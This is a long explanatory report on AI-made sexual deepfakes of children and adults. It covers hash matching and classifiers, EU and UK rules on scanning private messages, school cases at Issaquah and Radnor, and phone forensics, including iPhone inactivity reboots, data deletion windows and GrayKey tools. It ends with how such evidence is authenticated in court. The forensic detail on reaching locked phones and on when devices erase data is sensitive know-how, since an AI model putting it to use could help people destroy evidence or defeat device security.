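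*NCA Issues Warning to Parents As Shared Child Photos Exploited by AI* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a threat of this kind against a British school. According to the IWF, criminals took pupils' photos from the school's website, made more than 100 sexual images with AI, and tried to blackmail the school. Anyone who receives such a threat can report it at once, and analysts can then hash any images sent with it before the criminals publish them.

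### A new image is on no list

No AI-made image is on a hash list when it is created. Before generative AI, someone who wanted new abuse material needed access to a child, so much of what people traded was old and a hash list could catch it. A generator can produce a new image in seconds, and each image has its own hash.

IWF (2026) reported finding 6,310 AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025. The IWF's data page gives a slightly higher total for 2025, 4,586, but the trend is the same. Muncaster reports that AI-made videos increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

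These counts cover only the images that analysts found and assessed, which are probably a small part of what people made. They are also the images that hash lists can help with, since analysts have seen them and can add them. A fake that stays in a school group chat is unlikely to reach the IWF unless a child reports it. Some children do so through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline to let British children report nude pictures of themselves. It received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or altered the picture, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

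Two fakes made from the same photo may sometimes match each other. If a tool repaints only the clothes and leaves the face, pose and background alone, the rough layout could survive. A platform could then catch the second fake, but it might also block the girl's own clothed photo. It would be easy to test how often either happens with current nudify tools, and the results would help platforms decide where to set the matching threshold.

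### What classifiers add

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to recognise a type of image, so it can flag a picture that no one has seen before. It makes far more mistakes than a hash match. According to Wilde, internal research at ZAC NRW, the cybercrime prosecutors' office of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, found that classifiers for seized material wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of harmless images, including some pictures of flowers.

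As an invented example, suppose a messaging service carries ten million private photos a day and 100 of them show child abuse. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless photos would flag about 500,000 of them. Even if it caught 95 of the 100, only about one flag in 5,000 would be right. At 20 seconds a photo, checking one day's flags would take about 350 people a full eight-hour shift, and nearly all the photos they saw would be harmless private ones, such as strangers' holiday, baby and medical photos.

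That calculation overstates the false alarms a platform would face. The prosecutors' versions of the classifiers accept many false alarms in order to miss little abuse, which makes sense when police already have a suspect's hard drive. A platform would choose a much stricter setting. If it wrongly flagged one harmless photo in 10,000, reviewers would have about 1,000 a day to clear, but the classifier would miss more abuse.

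Wilde's deeper objection is that nobody can know in advance how well a classifier finds new material, because there is no set of unknown images to test it on. Hash matching can be tested by checking whether the program finds images that are on the list. Her objection seems right about the images a classifier misses, since reviewers would have to look through a huge random sample of private photos to estimate how many there are. It is too strong about false alarms, which a company can count as reviewers clear them. She asks only that any order to search for unknown material depend on a published plan for testing the system, registered before it goes live.

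A classifier adds little for fakes of adults. It can recognise nudity, which is usually legal, but it can't determine from the picture alone whether the woman shown consented, so a platform needs to hear from her.

Neither method identifies a person. In 2024 ZAC NRW declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to it had done nothing wrong, and someone else had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. The detection was correct about the images but led prosecutors to the wrong people. The unit has 13 prosecutors for this work, and one had to read each referral before dropping it.

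### A record of a picture that is gone

Disappearing messages need not protect someone who sends an image that is already on a hash list, because the server can compare the image with the list when it arrives, before any timer runs out. A US company that finds child abuse material this way must report it and preserve the contents for a year, even if the recipients' copies disappear the same day.

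In theory, a stored hash could show that a new image had passed through a service. Suppose Snap kept a PDQ hash of every photo with the sender's account name and the time. The boy's Snap would be gone by Tuesday evening, but its 256-bit hash would remain. If detectives later found a screenshot on a friend's phone whose hash differed from the stored one in 14 of the 256 bits, they could show that the boy's account had sent that picture on Monday, and not just some photo.

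The record has two limits. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash, so without a surviving copy to compare, the entry would prove little more than an ordinary log does. The company would also have to hash every picture in advance, because it can't tell which one a detective will ask about. Keeping those hashes is a form of data retention, and it reveals more than most metadata does, because anyone with the log and a copy of a protest leaflet could find every account that had sent it.

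Under EU rules, a messaging company that relies on the temporary permission to scan could not keep such a log anyway. The regulation's reasoning, set out in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), calls for companies to delete data immediately when a scan finds no suspected abuse. When a scan finds suspected abuse, the company may store the data for at most 12 months. That limit is close to the US preservation period, but US companies may choose to keep reported material longer, which seems to go beyond what the EU allows.

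Victims' hashes have a similar gap. If a woman sends StopNCII a hash on Thursday, it cannot match a Snap that the server deleted on Tuesday. It can still stop someone with a screenshot from posting the picture on a participating platform next month. That protects her, but it doesn't help her prove who started the abuse unless the platform keeps a record of who tried to upload the picture.

### Who may scan private messages?

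US companies may scan messages on their own servers but do not have to. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so a messaging company needs an exception to compare private photos with a hash list.

The EU first granted a temporary exception in 2021 and extended it to April 3, 2026. In March the European Parliament rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that investigations would suffer, but the exception lapsed. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Because they include some of the largest services, their decision probably removed the only chance to see how much investigations depend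 on the permission.

The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, brought the proposal back, and in July the Parliament approved it with an amendment that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. Governments adopted that text on July 23, with 25 in favour, one against and one abstaining. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026) reports that some lawmakers had hoped the amendment would lead governments to reject the whole measure.

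So a company may now scan unencrypted private messages in the EU until April 3, 2028, and it doesn't have to. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, attaches conditions:

- The scanning may look only for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children.
- Companies may not scan audio.
- A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it.
- Each company must publish yearly figures, including how many cases it found and how often its technology was wrong. The first reports fall due in early 2027.

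The first condition excludes adults. A company can use the exception to look for a fake nude of a 15-year-old in private messages, but not for a fake nude of her teacher. StopNCII hashes are therefore much more useful in the EU against public posts than against private messages.

The regulation excludes any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". A picture sent with this encryption can only be hashed on the sender's phone before it is encrypted, a method called client-side scanning. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and later dropped it after heavy criticism. The words "will be applied" appear to rule out client-side scanning under the EU exception. France objected in a formal statement that the wording was very broad, although it had voted to welcome the extension itself.

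In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of May 18 recommended that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. According to its explanatory note, the measure aims to stop repeated uploads of known images, so that victims don't have to keep reporting them. A service that prefers another method has to prove that the method is as effective. Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until September 30 to put their measures in place, and opened an enforcement programme three weeks before that deadline. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

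Ofcom's measure would not have caught the picture on the Sixth Ward bus, even if Louisiana had the same rule. The UK's Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom's codes recommend this kind of scanning for private messages, so the measure does not cover a Snap sent to six friends. It should help once somebody posts the picture publicly, provided the victim or a platform has already hashed it.

### Objections and replies

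The main objection to scanning is that it interferes with the privacy of all users, as the regulation that permits it acknowledges. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion is still unlawful when companies do it voluntarily. In his view, a search of private messages needs a concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and should look only for known material. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports his statement and names the companies that scan voluntarily as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo.

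Supporters answer that hash matching is a narrow search. Comparing fingerprints with a list reveals nothing about a picture that doesn't match. The IWF described the technology in November 2025 as effective, already in use and respectful of privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, a summary from the community site anoni.net. This is a good answer if the list contains only confirmed abuse images. But it depends on trusting whoever maintains the list, because a company cannot tell from a hash what the picture shows, and a government could press for other images to be added.

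An open letter from academics also warned that someone could make a harmless picture with the same hash as a listed one, then use it to frame people or overwhelm the police. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection has used hashing tools for more than ten years, and its tools have led to the removal of millions of images and videos. Its *EU academic letter response* compares this kind of sabotage to making false reports to the fire department. The comparison holds if a person looks at the picture before it is reported to the police. However, the EU regulation requires that check only for newly discovered material, so a forged match with a known image could reach the police without anyone having looked at it.

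More than 500 scientists wrote in September 2025 that any detection on the device undermines the protection that end-to-end encryption is meant to give, and that no algorithm can find unknown abuse material without many errors. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes their letter in *‘Danger to Democracy’*. Nearly 600 signed a new letter before a meeting of EU ambassadors on December 2, 2026, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The Canadian Centre's experience is a strong counterargument on known images, but it does not address either of the scientists' objections.

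The European Commission bases its case for scanning largely on the growth of abuse material. It reports that newly created material has increased more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). Breyer replies that the Commission, in its own 2025 evaluation, could not link scanning to convictions and called the available data insufficient to judge whether scanning was proportionate. Both are probably right, since the problem is growing and the companies and governments that want to scan have not yet shown how much scanning helps.

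Negotiators are now deciding what a permanent law should allow, and AI-made images make the choice harder. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular suspects, with advance approval, so companies could not look for newly generated fakes. The governments' version would let companies look for them, but only classifiers could do this, and most of their errors affect innocent people.

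Spain's representative supported scanning by pointing to more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish groups had found on TikTok. This example is a better argument for checking public posts, which needs no exception to message confidentiality, than for searching private messages.

The three institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law. A draft leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which is chairing the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for them in voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies scan on the device. Negotiators are due to finish on December 8, but Reuter reports that they had not settled the main points as of December 2. If they fail, the temporary exception, which excludes encrypted messages, continues until April 2028.

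## Who reaches the evidence first, and what can they do with it?

Hash matching works without an investigator, but it does little about a fake nude that stays among classmates. The first adult to hear of one is usually a parent, teacher or counselor, who often has not seen the picture. The case may then pass to a school deputy or patrol officer, a detective, and finally a forensic examiner, who extracts and interprets the data on seized devices. Each has stronger legal powers and better tools than the last, but gets the case later, when less evidence is left.

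### The school

American school staff can search a student's belongings if they reasonably suspect that the student has broken a rule, a standard the Supreme Court set in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985). The law is less settled on how far they can search a phone. They cannot make Snapchat or a nudify service hand over anything. Many also know little about the problem, according to survey data in Banerji's Education Week article, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (2026).

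One of the earliest school cases was at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, in October 2023. According to the police report, a 14-year-old boy used photos from social media and school events to make fake nudes of at least six girls, and students shared them on Snapchat. The Snoqualmie Valley Record's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) recounts the report day by day.

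The principal said that staff learned of the images on Wednesday, October 18. The police chief put it a day earlier, according to Issaquah Reporter's *Issaquah teen distributes AI-generated nude photos of female students* (2023). On Thursday the assistant principal interviewed the boy, who admitted making some of the images. She found none on his phone. The school did not call the police, who heard about the case on Friday from a girl's parents.

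On Monday the assistant principal told a detective that police would need a search warrant to see the school's documents. When the detective asked why she had not reported the images, she replied, "What was she supposed to report?" The detective told her she was a mandatory reporter, someone legally required to report suspected child abuse. She reported the case to child protection on Tuesday, six days after staff learned of it.

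Her question had some basis, since the district's lawyers said that schools did not have to report fake images to the police, and Washington's reporting law did not mention them. But the district's own procedure told staff to report suspicions without first verifying them. According to 404 Media's *‘What Was She Supposed to Report?’*, the staff member who led the school's investigation had a conflict of interest because she was herself a victim of one of the fakes.

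Five freshman girls at Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, heard on December 2, 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes Snapchat messages in which the boy told friends that his parents had taken his phone and that he was writing from a school-issued device. He had paid $250 for Movely, an app from Apple's App Store that animates photos. The next morning he stayed home, but his friends came to school, and one girl texted her mother from there that they were now denying they had seen anything.

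The girls' parents emailed the school that morning. Administrators interviewed students and, the district says, contacted police and child welfare the same day they spoke with families. Parents objected to how administrators handled the interviews. A male assistant principal interviewed girls alone, although the parents had asked the school to contact them first. *Mom, they think I'm lying* (O'Halloran, 2026) takes its title from what one girl told her mother in a tearful phone call.

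According to parents quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*, the principal told one girl that it was the boys' word against hers, and that her family would have to call the police if they wanted anyone to search a phone.

A week after the girls first heard of the videos, Radnor's police chief said his department had no copy and was trying to separate "the rumor mill vs. reality" (O'Halloran, 2025, *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students*). Parents say police told them that the boy admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis, and that the app and the videos were gone from his phone. They also say police did not subpoena the app or any social media company. On January 16, the district and police told families that no evidence shared with police showed "anything inappropriate".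 A week later, police announced they had charged a juvenile with harassment.

The Inquirer also describes a March 2025 case in the nearby Council Rock district, where the school was slower but police got much further.

| | Issaquah, 2023 | Radnor, 2025 | Council Rock, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When police heard | Two days after staff did, from parents | The day the school spoke with families, according to the district | Five days after boys told the principal, according to parents |
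| What the school did first | Interviewed students, including the boy | Interviewed students, including some of the girls alone | Met the accused boy and his father |
| Images | None on the boy's phone when the assistant principal looked | Police found none | Police got images from Snapchat |
| Result | Temporary expulsion | Harassment charge against one boy | Court findings of delinquency against two boys, according to parents |

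In Council Rock, data from Snapchat led police to a second boy and a total of 11 victims. Someone had probably saved or reported the images, because Snap would otherwise have deleted them. Parents call the demand to Snapchat a subpoena, although police usually need a warrant to obtain pictures.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Radnor's police. If the boy only showed the videos on his own phone, Snap never had them. But the girls first heard about the videos from boys discussing them on Snapchat, so Snap might have held some of those messages.

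Schools can lose evidence even when they call the police promptly. Once questioned, the accused boy knows that someone has complained, and if he goes home with his phone he can delete everything on it. Friends questioned together can agree on a story. A girl who feels disbelieved in an interview may be less willing to show messages or name the person who warned her.

Radnor's new rules deal with part of this, though they would not recover a deleted video. In April the school board banned sexualised AI images of other people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’*, 2026). Under rules presented in May, the district would consider a student's age, sex and background when deciding who should be present at an interview (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts*, 2026).

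Copying the picture is another mistake. A teacher who photographs a student's screen and emails the photo to the principal has put what may be CSAM on a personal phone and two school accounts. The REPORT Act's protection does not clearly cover a teacher. It is safer to write down who has the picture, on which device and under which username, and to ask an officer to collect it.

A late report can also mean more victims. Bot Mutiny reports that the families suing Lancaster Country Day School allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 and that the two boys went on making images until at least May 2024. Prosecutors decided not to charge the school for failing to report, citing a loophole in Pennsylvania's reporting law. The boys received probation in March 2026 and must pay $12,000 in restitution.

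### The first officer

Unlike a principal, a patrol officer or school deputy can send Snap a preservation request and take the phone. Police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but if they have good reason to think it holds evidence, they can often keep it from its owner while they apply for one.

*Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard steps for seizing a device. The officer leaves the device off if it is already off, and otherwise keeps it on because switching it off destroys data in working memory. The officer then puts it in a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals, so that nobody can erase it remotely, and starts a chain-of-custody record of everyone who handles it. Sanna and colleagues, who work as forensic consultants in Italy, say from experience that police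 sometimes get these steps wrong.

*Exploring Usability and Legal Practice* (Hoppmann, Lassak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which about 73% of patrol officers thought that specialist units should handle digital evidence. That is sensible for extracting data, which an untrained officer can easily spoil, but it is a bad reason to leave the phone with the boy until a specialist is free. If an officer hands it back on Wednesday because there is no picture to see, there may be nothing left to search by Friday.

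Waiting for the picture before contacting the company is a similar mistake, and adults at Sixth Ward may have made it. A preservation request needs a username and dates but not the picture, and friends usually know a boy's Snapchat name.

Lost evidence also affects cases other than image abuse. Reveal's *What Every Organization Should Know About Evidence Preservation* cites a BBC finding that more than 30,000 prosecutions in England and Wales, including more than 550 for sexual offences, did not proceed between October 2020 and September 2024 because evidence was missing, lost or damaged. The figure covers both physical and digital evidence, so it does not show how often a deleted message was the cause.

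### The detective

A specialist detective can write warrants and knows which companies to ask. These cases are no longer rare for police. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 56% of law enforcement professionals had come across nudify tools used on minors. That figure does not measure how many of them knew how to investigate such a case.

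Radnor shows how much there may be to ask for when the phone is empty. If the messages that 404 Media quotes are accurate, a detective could have looked in four places:

- Apple, for the record of a $250 subscription, which deleting the app would not erase
- Movely's operator, for the uploaded photos, the videos and the account details, if it kept them
- Snap, for the boys' account records and any messages that someone had saved
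- the school-issued device, which the school could have set aside without touching anyone's private phone.

None of these was certain to produce a video, but a payment to Movely and a set of uploads showing five classmates would have been better evidence than the boy's description of what he made. The choice of what to ask for may also have affected the charge. Pennsylvania treats AI-made sexual images of minors as child sexual abuse material, but a prosecutor bringing that charge has to show what was in the video.

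### A seized phone goes on deleting

Seizing a phone stops its owner from deleting things by hand, but the phone can still make its data harder to reach. An iPhone encrypts its contents, and after someone enters the passcode, it keeps some of the keys in memory while it is switched on, even when the screen is locked. Forensic tools can get at much more of the data in that state. Since iOS 18.1 (late 2024), an iPhone that nobody has unlocked for 72 hours restarts and drops those keys until someone enters the passcode again. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Police forensic tools may bypass key phone security feature* explains the feature as protection for journalists and others whose phones may be seized.

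A Faraday bag does not stop the timer, because the timer runs on the phone itself. Matthew Gamette, director of Idaho's state police laboratories, warned officers and prosecutors about this in a one-page notice (Gamette (2025), in *Apple iOS 18 (released 9/16/2024) New Security “Inactivity Reboot” Feature*). Android phones were not affected then, but according to Magnet Forensics' *Preserving evidence in the age of inactivity timers*, Android now has a similar timer.

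Suppose an officer takes a boy's iPhone at 3 p.m. on a Friday, just after he has locked it. It will restart at 3 p.m. on Monday. If a detective starts the warrant application on Monday morning, the examiner will have a few hours at most. The restart hardly matters if the boy or his parents give the police the passcode, so Gamette tells officers to try to get the passcode at the scene.

The passcode does not help with data that the phone deletes on a schedule. Magnet Forensics' *The importance of preservation for iOS devices* lists how long an iPhone keeps each type of data. The last column shows what each type might contribute to a deepfake case.

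| Data | Deleted after | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Cached locations | 7 days | Where the phone was when someone made or sent the image |
| KnowledgeC, a log of how the phone was used | About 28 days | Whether its owner ran a nudify app |
| Biome, another log of activity | 30 days | The same |
| Recently deleted photos | 30 days | The fake itself |
| Recently deleted iMessages | 30 days | What the students said about it |
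| Safari history | 30 days | Visits to a nudify website |

At Issaquah, the boy used a nudify website in Safari, so for about a month his browser history might have confirmed what his friends said. At Radnor, a video that the boy deleted on December 3 could have stayed in the phone's recently deleted photos until about January 2, unless he emptied that album too. The police announced the end of their investigation two weeks after that date.

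Some system logs disappear sooner, overwritten within hours or days, according to the *Position on Timely Preservation via Digital Acquisition* (2025) from SWGDE, a US working group that writes forensic standards. Forensic Magazine's *Data Preservation on Mobile Devices* criticizes courts for still often relying on old advice that airplane mode or a Faraday bag is enough to preserve data.

SWGDE wants examiners to copy a seized phone promptly but wait for legal authority before looking at the copy. It compares this with *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), in which the Supreme Court let police stop a man from entering his home alone while they obtained a warrant. It also argues that an early copy can help the defence, for example by preserving signs that malicious software was responsible. The same applies to AI-generated fakes, since a boy who only received a picture needs the logs showing that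 he never ran the tool that made it.

Copying is the weak point, because a full copy of a phone puts years of messages in police hands before a judge has considered the case, whereas a man kept outside his house for a short time still has his privacy. SWGDE acknowledges that current tools sometimes display data while copying it, and asks for a setting that prevents this. Magnet Forensics, which sells such tools, quotes SWGDE's statement in its marketing and says some of its staff contributed to it. The statement may still be right, but Magnet's involvement is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell these tools.

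Magnet's answer is GrayKey Preserve, a device meant for use before a phone reaches the laboratory, and an "Evidence Preservation Mode" in its ordinary GrayKey unlocking tool. The company was advertising both in 2025, and they drew wide attention in October 2026, when 404 Media reported on a leaked training video. In the video, a Magnet employee says the tools counter the 72-hour restart and scheduled deletion, and can keep the data "for an infinite amount of time" (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "iPhone"*). Magnet also claims the process takes minutes and protects the owner's privacy.

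If the tool only holds the phone in its current state, it intrudes less than copying the whole phone, and it would give a detective time to write a proper warrant. But these are the seller's claims, and the method may not work for long. Schneier expects that Apple can now find and fix the flaw, as it did with the stored Signal notifications.

Phone security can also stop examiners altogether. In January 2026 the FBI seized a *Washington Post* reporter's iPhone during a leak investigation and could not extract its data because it was in Lockdown Mode, a setting that strengthens the phone's security. Apple's protections apply equally to that reporter and to a boy with a fake nude on his phone, so a tool that gets police into the boy's phone would also work on the reporter's.

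### The laboratory queue

Early copying matters because examiners often cannot start work on a device for a long time. Hoppmann and colleagues surveyed 101 people in the justice system of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, including 46 prosecutors, 15 judges and 7 forensic experts. Nearly all said backlogs of digital evidence play a significant role in investigations and trials. The survey did not measure how long devices wait.

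Access to forensic expertise was patchy. Of the 94 people who were not forensic experts, 38 said their organisation employed one, 35 said it did not, and 21 did not know. The most common reason given for not employing one was lack of money. Forty-five of the 101 had attended related training in the past five years, but only three of the 15 judges had.

The sharpest disagreement was over triage, a quick first look to decide which devices deserve a full examination. Of those who were not forensic experts, 85% agreed that technical triage makes the work more efficient, but four of the seven experts disagreed, three of them strongly. Seven people are too few to represent a profession, but their doubts are justified when the evidence involves fakes. A quick search for known abusive images will miss a new one, and an investigator in a hurry may hand back a phone whose only evidence is a log entry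 for a deleted app.

The survey also does not include the officers who seize most phones. Its organisers invited the police through the state's ministries, but only the justice system took part. The survey left out questions about child abuse cases because they are so sensitive.

Staff shortages may make the queues longer. Hoppmann and colleagues cite early results from an international study of forensic experts' well-being, in which 36% planned to leave the profession within a year and another 20% were unsure. In their own survey, 86% of respondents thought it was somewhat or very difficult to recruit such experts.

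### Too many tips, with too little in them

The CyberTipline also brings police cases that no teacher or parent has reported. Stanford University researchers interviewed 66 people in companies, government and nonprofits for a 2024 study of the system. They found that officers had more reports than they could investigate and often could not tell which ones would lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the victim. If nobody at the company had looked at a file, police often needed a warrant to open it.

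Since then, the REPORT Act has given police more time to reach a tip, but it has also increased the number of tips by requiring companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking. NCMEC says that reports of enticement rose by 158% from 2024 to 2025, and reports of trafficking by 323%. Part of that rise is due to the new requirement rather than an increase in crime.

NCMEC received more than 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 1.5 million of them linked to generative AI, according to a summary by ThreatCluster, a site that tracks security news. NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. That sorting is valuable, but a report that a classmate had made a fake nude of a 14-year-old would probably not be among them.

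Some AI-linked reports involve uses of AI other than fake images, such as someone using a chatbot to help groom a child. Many others don't include enough information to show how AI was used. NCMEC counted more than 133,000 of these in its first look at the 2025 data, and its more recent page on generative AI gives a figure above 200,000 (NCMEC). If that figure also covers 2025, it is about 13% of the AI-linked reports.

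The companies rarely say which files are AI-made. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. The report form has had an option for this since October 2023. A missing label slows police down, because realistic fakes make it harder to identify victims, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out.

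The Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, over the quality of their reports. The companies sent about 17 million, many without details that investigators need. A fuller report also gives police more information about a user who may be innocent, so the useful additions are details that identify the account and the image, such as the IP address, the time and the file itself.

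### What would help

The simplest improvement is to call the police early. A bill that passed Pennsylvania's Senate unanimously in November 2025, and was still before the legislature in May 2026, would require school staff to report explicit AI images of minors as child abuse. It would settle the question the Issaquah assistant principal asked, but it would also bring more children to the attention of police, including some who only opened a message. The Radnor case suggests that calling the police is not enough if nobody then contacts the companies.

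In the German survey, 95% of respondents wanted police and lawyers to be taught more about digital evidence, but the survey cannot show that trained officers lose less of it. For patrol officers and school deputies, the most useful training would probably be short and cover the first day's tasks: getting the usernames, sending the preservation request, securing the phone and asking for the passcode.

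Written guides help only if they suit the person holding the phone. SWGDE's best-practice guide for mobile devices covers both field and laboratory work, but it is for personnel already qualified to collect digital evidence. Gamette's notice is a better model for everyone else. Its single page gives the deadline, an instruction to officers to apply for the warrant at once, and a list of whom to call, including a number to try if neither examiner answers. Most people in the German survey also liked the idea of an app to guide officers through a seizure. Such guides need frequent updates, as the notice's statement about Android shows.

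Shared laboratories spread the cost of tools and experts across departments that could not afford their own. Distance is a drawback, because an officer has to get an iPhone to the laboratory, with a warrant, within three days. In the German survey, prosecutors with forensic experts in their own office rated the office's skills and handling of digital evidence much higher than other prosecutors rated theirs, but they did not rate its resources any higher. Better-run offices may be more likely to hire experts, so this does not prove that the experts caused the difference. A small force might get much of the benefit by keeping a preservation device locally and having phones examined elsewhere.

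A single contact point may be the most worthwhile measure for schools, which see such cases too rarely to become good at handling them. Ninety of the 101 Germans wanted a knowledge system shared across organisations, and one of the main uses they gave for it was finding the right expert. In Radnor, one board member suggested keeping outside help on hand, and a victim's mother asked that staff immediately notify the district's central administrators and its Title IX coordinator, who handles sex discrimination complaints. A coordinator can make sure someone supports the girls, but cannot send a preservation request. The contact point therefore has to include a named detective who answers at weekends, because the deadlines keep running then.

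## Will the evidence stand up in court?

By the time a fake nude case reaches court, the original message is usually gone. The prosecutor may have a screenshot, a witness who saw the picture, the messaging company's account records, and files from a seized phone. American courts require each of these to pass an easy test of authenticity. Convincing the judge or jury is harder and usually takes more than one of these kinds of evidence.

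### The test for authenticity

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. One witness who testifies "that's the picture he sent me" is normally enough. School cases usually go to state courts, often before a juvenile judge sitting without a jury, and most states have similar rules.

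When a boy is accused of sending a fake nude of a girl, the prosecutor offers the image as the picture he sent, not as a true picture of her. Everyone may agree that AI made the image and still disagree about whether the screenshot of it is genuine.

Iowa courts can admit a recording that no eyewitness can fully vouch for if someone testifies that the recording process produces accurate pictures. This is known as the "silent witness" theory. In *State of Iowa vs. Terence Edward Manning Jr* (2025), the recording was a shop's security video of an assault. A police officer could not vouch for it, and the victim could do so only up to the moment he blacked out. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors could introduce a school bus video with the same kind of testimony, even if no passenger remembered the whole ride.

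### What each piece can prove

The student who took a screenshot can authenticate it by testifying that it shows what was on the screen. If the student is anonymous, the prosecutor can rely on distinctive details, such as a nickname that only the boy uses. The defence will point out that a screenshot is easy to edit and carries none of the original message's metadata.

A **witness** who opened the picture can describe it even if no copy exists. Rule 1002 normally requires the original to prove what a picture showed, but Rule 1004 allows other evidence if every original is lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed them in bad faith. A Snap that the server deleted on schedule should qualify. The witness must have seen the picture, and the girls who went to the counselor at Sixth Ward had only heard about it. The defence can attack a classmate's memory, or suggest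 that he is blaming someone else to protect himself. Testimony that "she was naked" may also be too vague where the law requires a particular kind of nudity.

**Account records** need no live witness to authenticate them, because Rule 902 lets the company send a signed certificate instead. The defence can still argue that the information is wrong, but more often it will accept the records and say that somebody else was using the account. This is sometimes true. German prosecutors, for example, dropped some 2,300 investigations because accounts had been hijacked.

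**Files on a phone** can also be admitted with a certificate, if the examiner's copy has the same cryptographic hash as the original data. An expert is needed to explain what the files mean. The defence can argue that the app saved the picture automatically, or that the forensic tool misread the data, as Cellebrite did when it dated a Telegram chat seven years too early.

Staff turnover can make evidence harder to use in court. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what an absent analyst had reported. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most lower courts seem to read this as barring experts even from relying on such a report. If the examiner who extracted a phone's data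 has left by the time of the trial, the prosecutor may need to find that person or have someone else redo the work.

Files can be very persuasive evidence. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield took about 50 minutes to convict a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images. Data from his computer showed that he had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as abused minors (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

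### One screenshot, with and without account records

Suppose a boy sends a fake nude to six friends on Snapchat at 4:02 p.m. on a Monday. One friend opens it at 4:39 and takes a screenshot, which shows the picture under the boy's name. The boy says the friend made the nude himself and is framing him.

| | Screenshot and the friend's testimony | The same, with Snap's records |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pass Rule 901(a)? | Yes | Yes |
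| Who sent it | The name on the screen, which the friend could have faked | The boy's account, and the IP address it used |
| When | The friend's word and his phone's clock | 4:02 p.m. in the company's log |
| What it showed | The picture | The picture, but only because of the screenshot |
| The boy's best reply | "He put my name on his own picture" | "I sent him an ordinary photo, and he swapped it" |

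Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge starts out thinking the two stories are equally likely. If the boy sent the nude, there is a 90% chance that Snap's records show a photo going from his account to the friend's at the right time. If the friend made everything up, the chance is 10%, because he might have built his story around a real Snap. A matching record then makes the odds 9 to 1 that the boy sent the nude. If the records show no such message, the odds are 9 to 1 that the friend made it up, so an innocent boy has good reason to download his own account data quickly.

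Odds of 9 to 1 would easily be enough to win a civil lawsuit, but they should not satisfy a court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, as American juvenile courts do before finding a child delinquent. Testimony from a second recipient would help more than more records would, because the friend could not easily have swapped the picture on someone else's phone.

### Calling a real picture fake

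Deepfakes also let guilty people claim that real evidence is fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". A boy who forwarded a girl's real nude photo could claim that it was AI-made and that he thought it was a joke. That might not clear him, since sharing a real or AI-made nude can be a crime, but it could change the charge.

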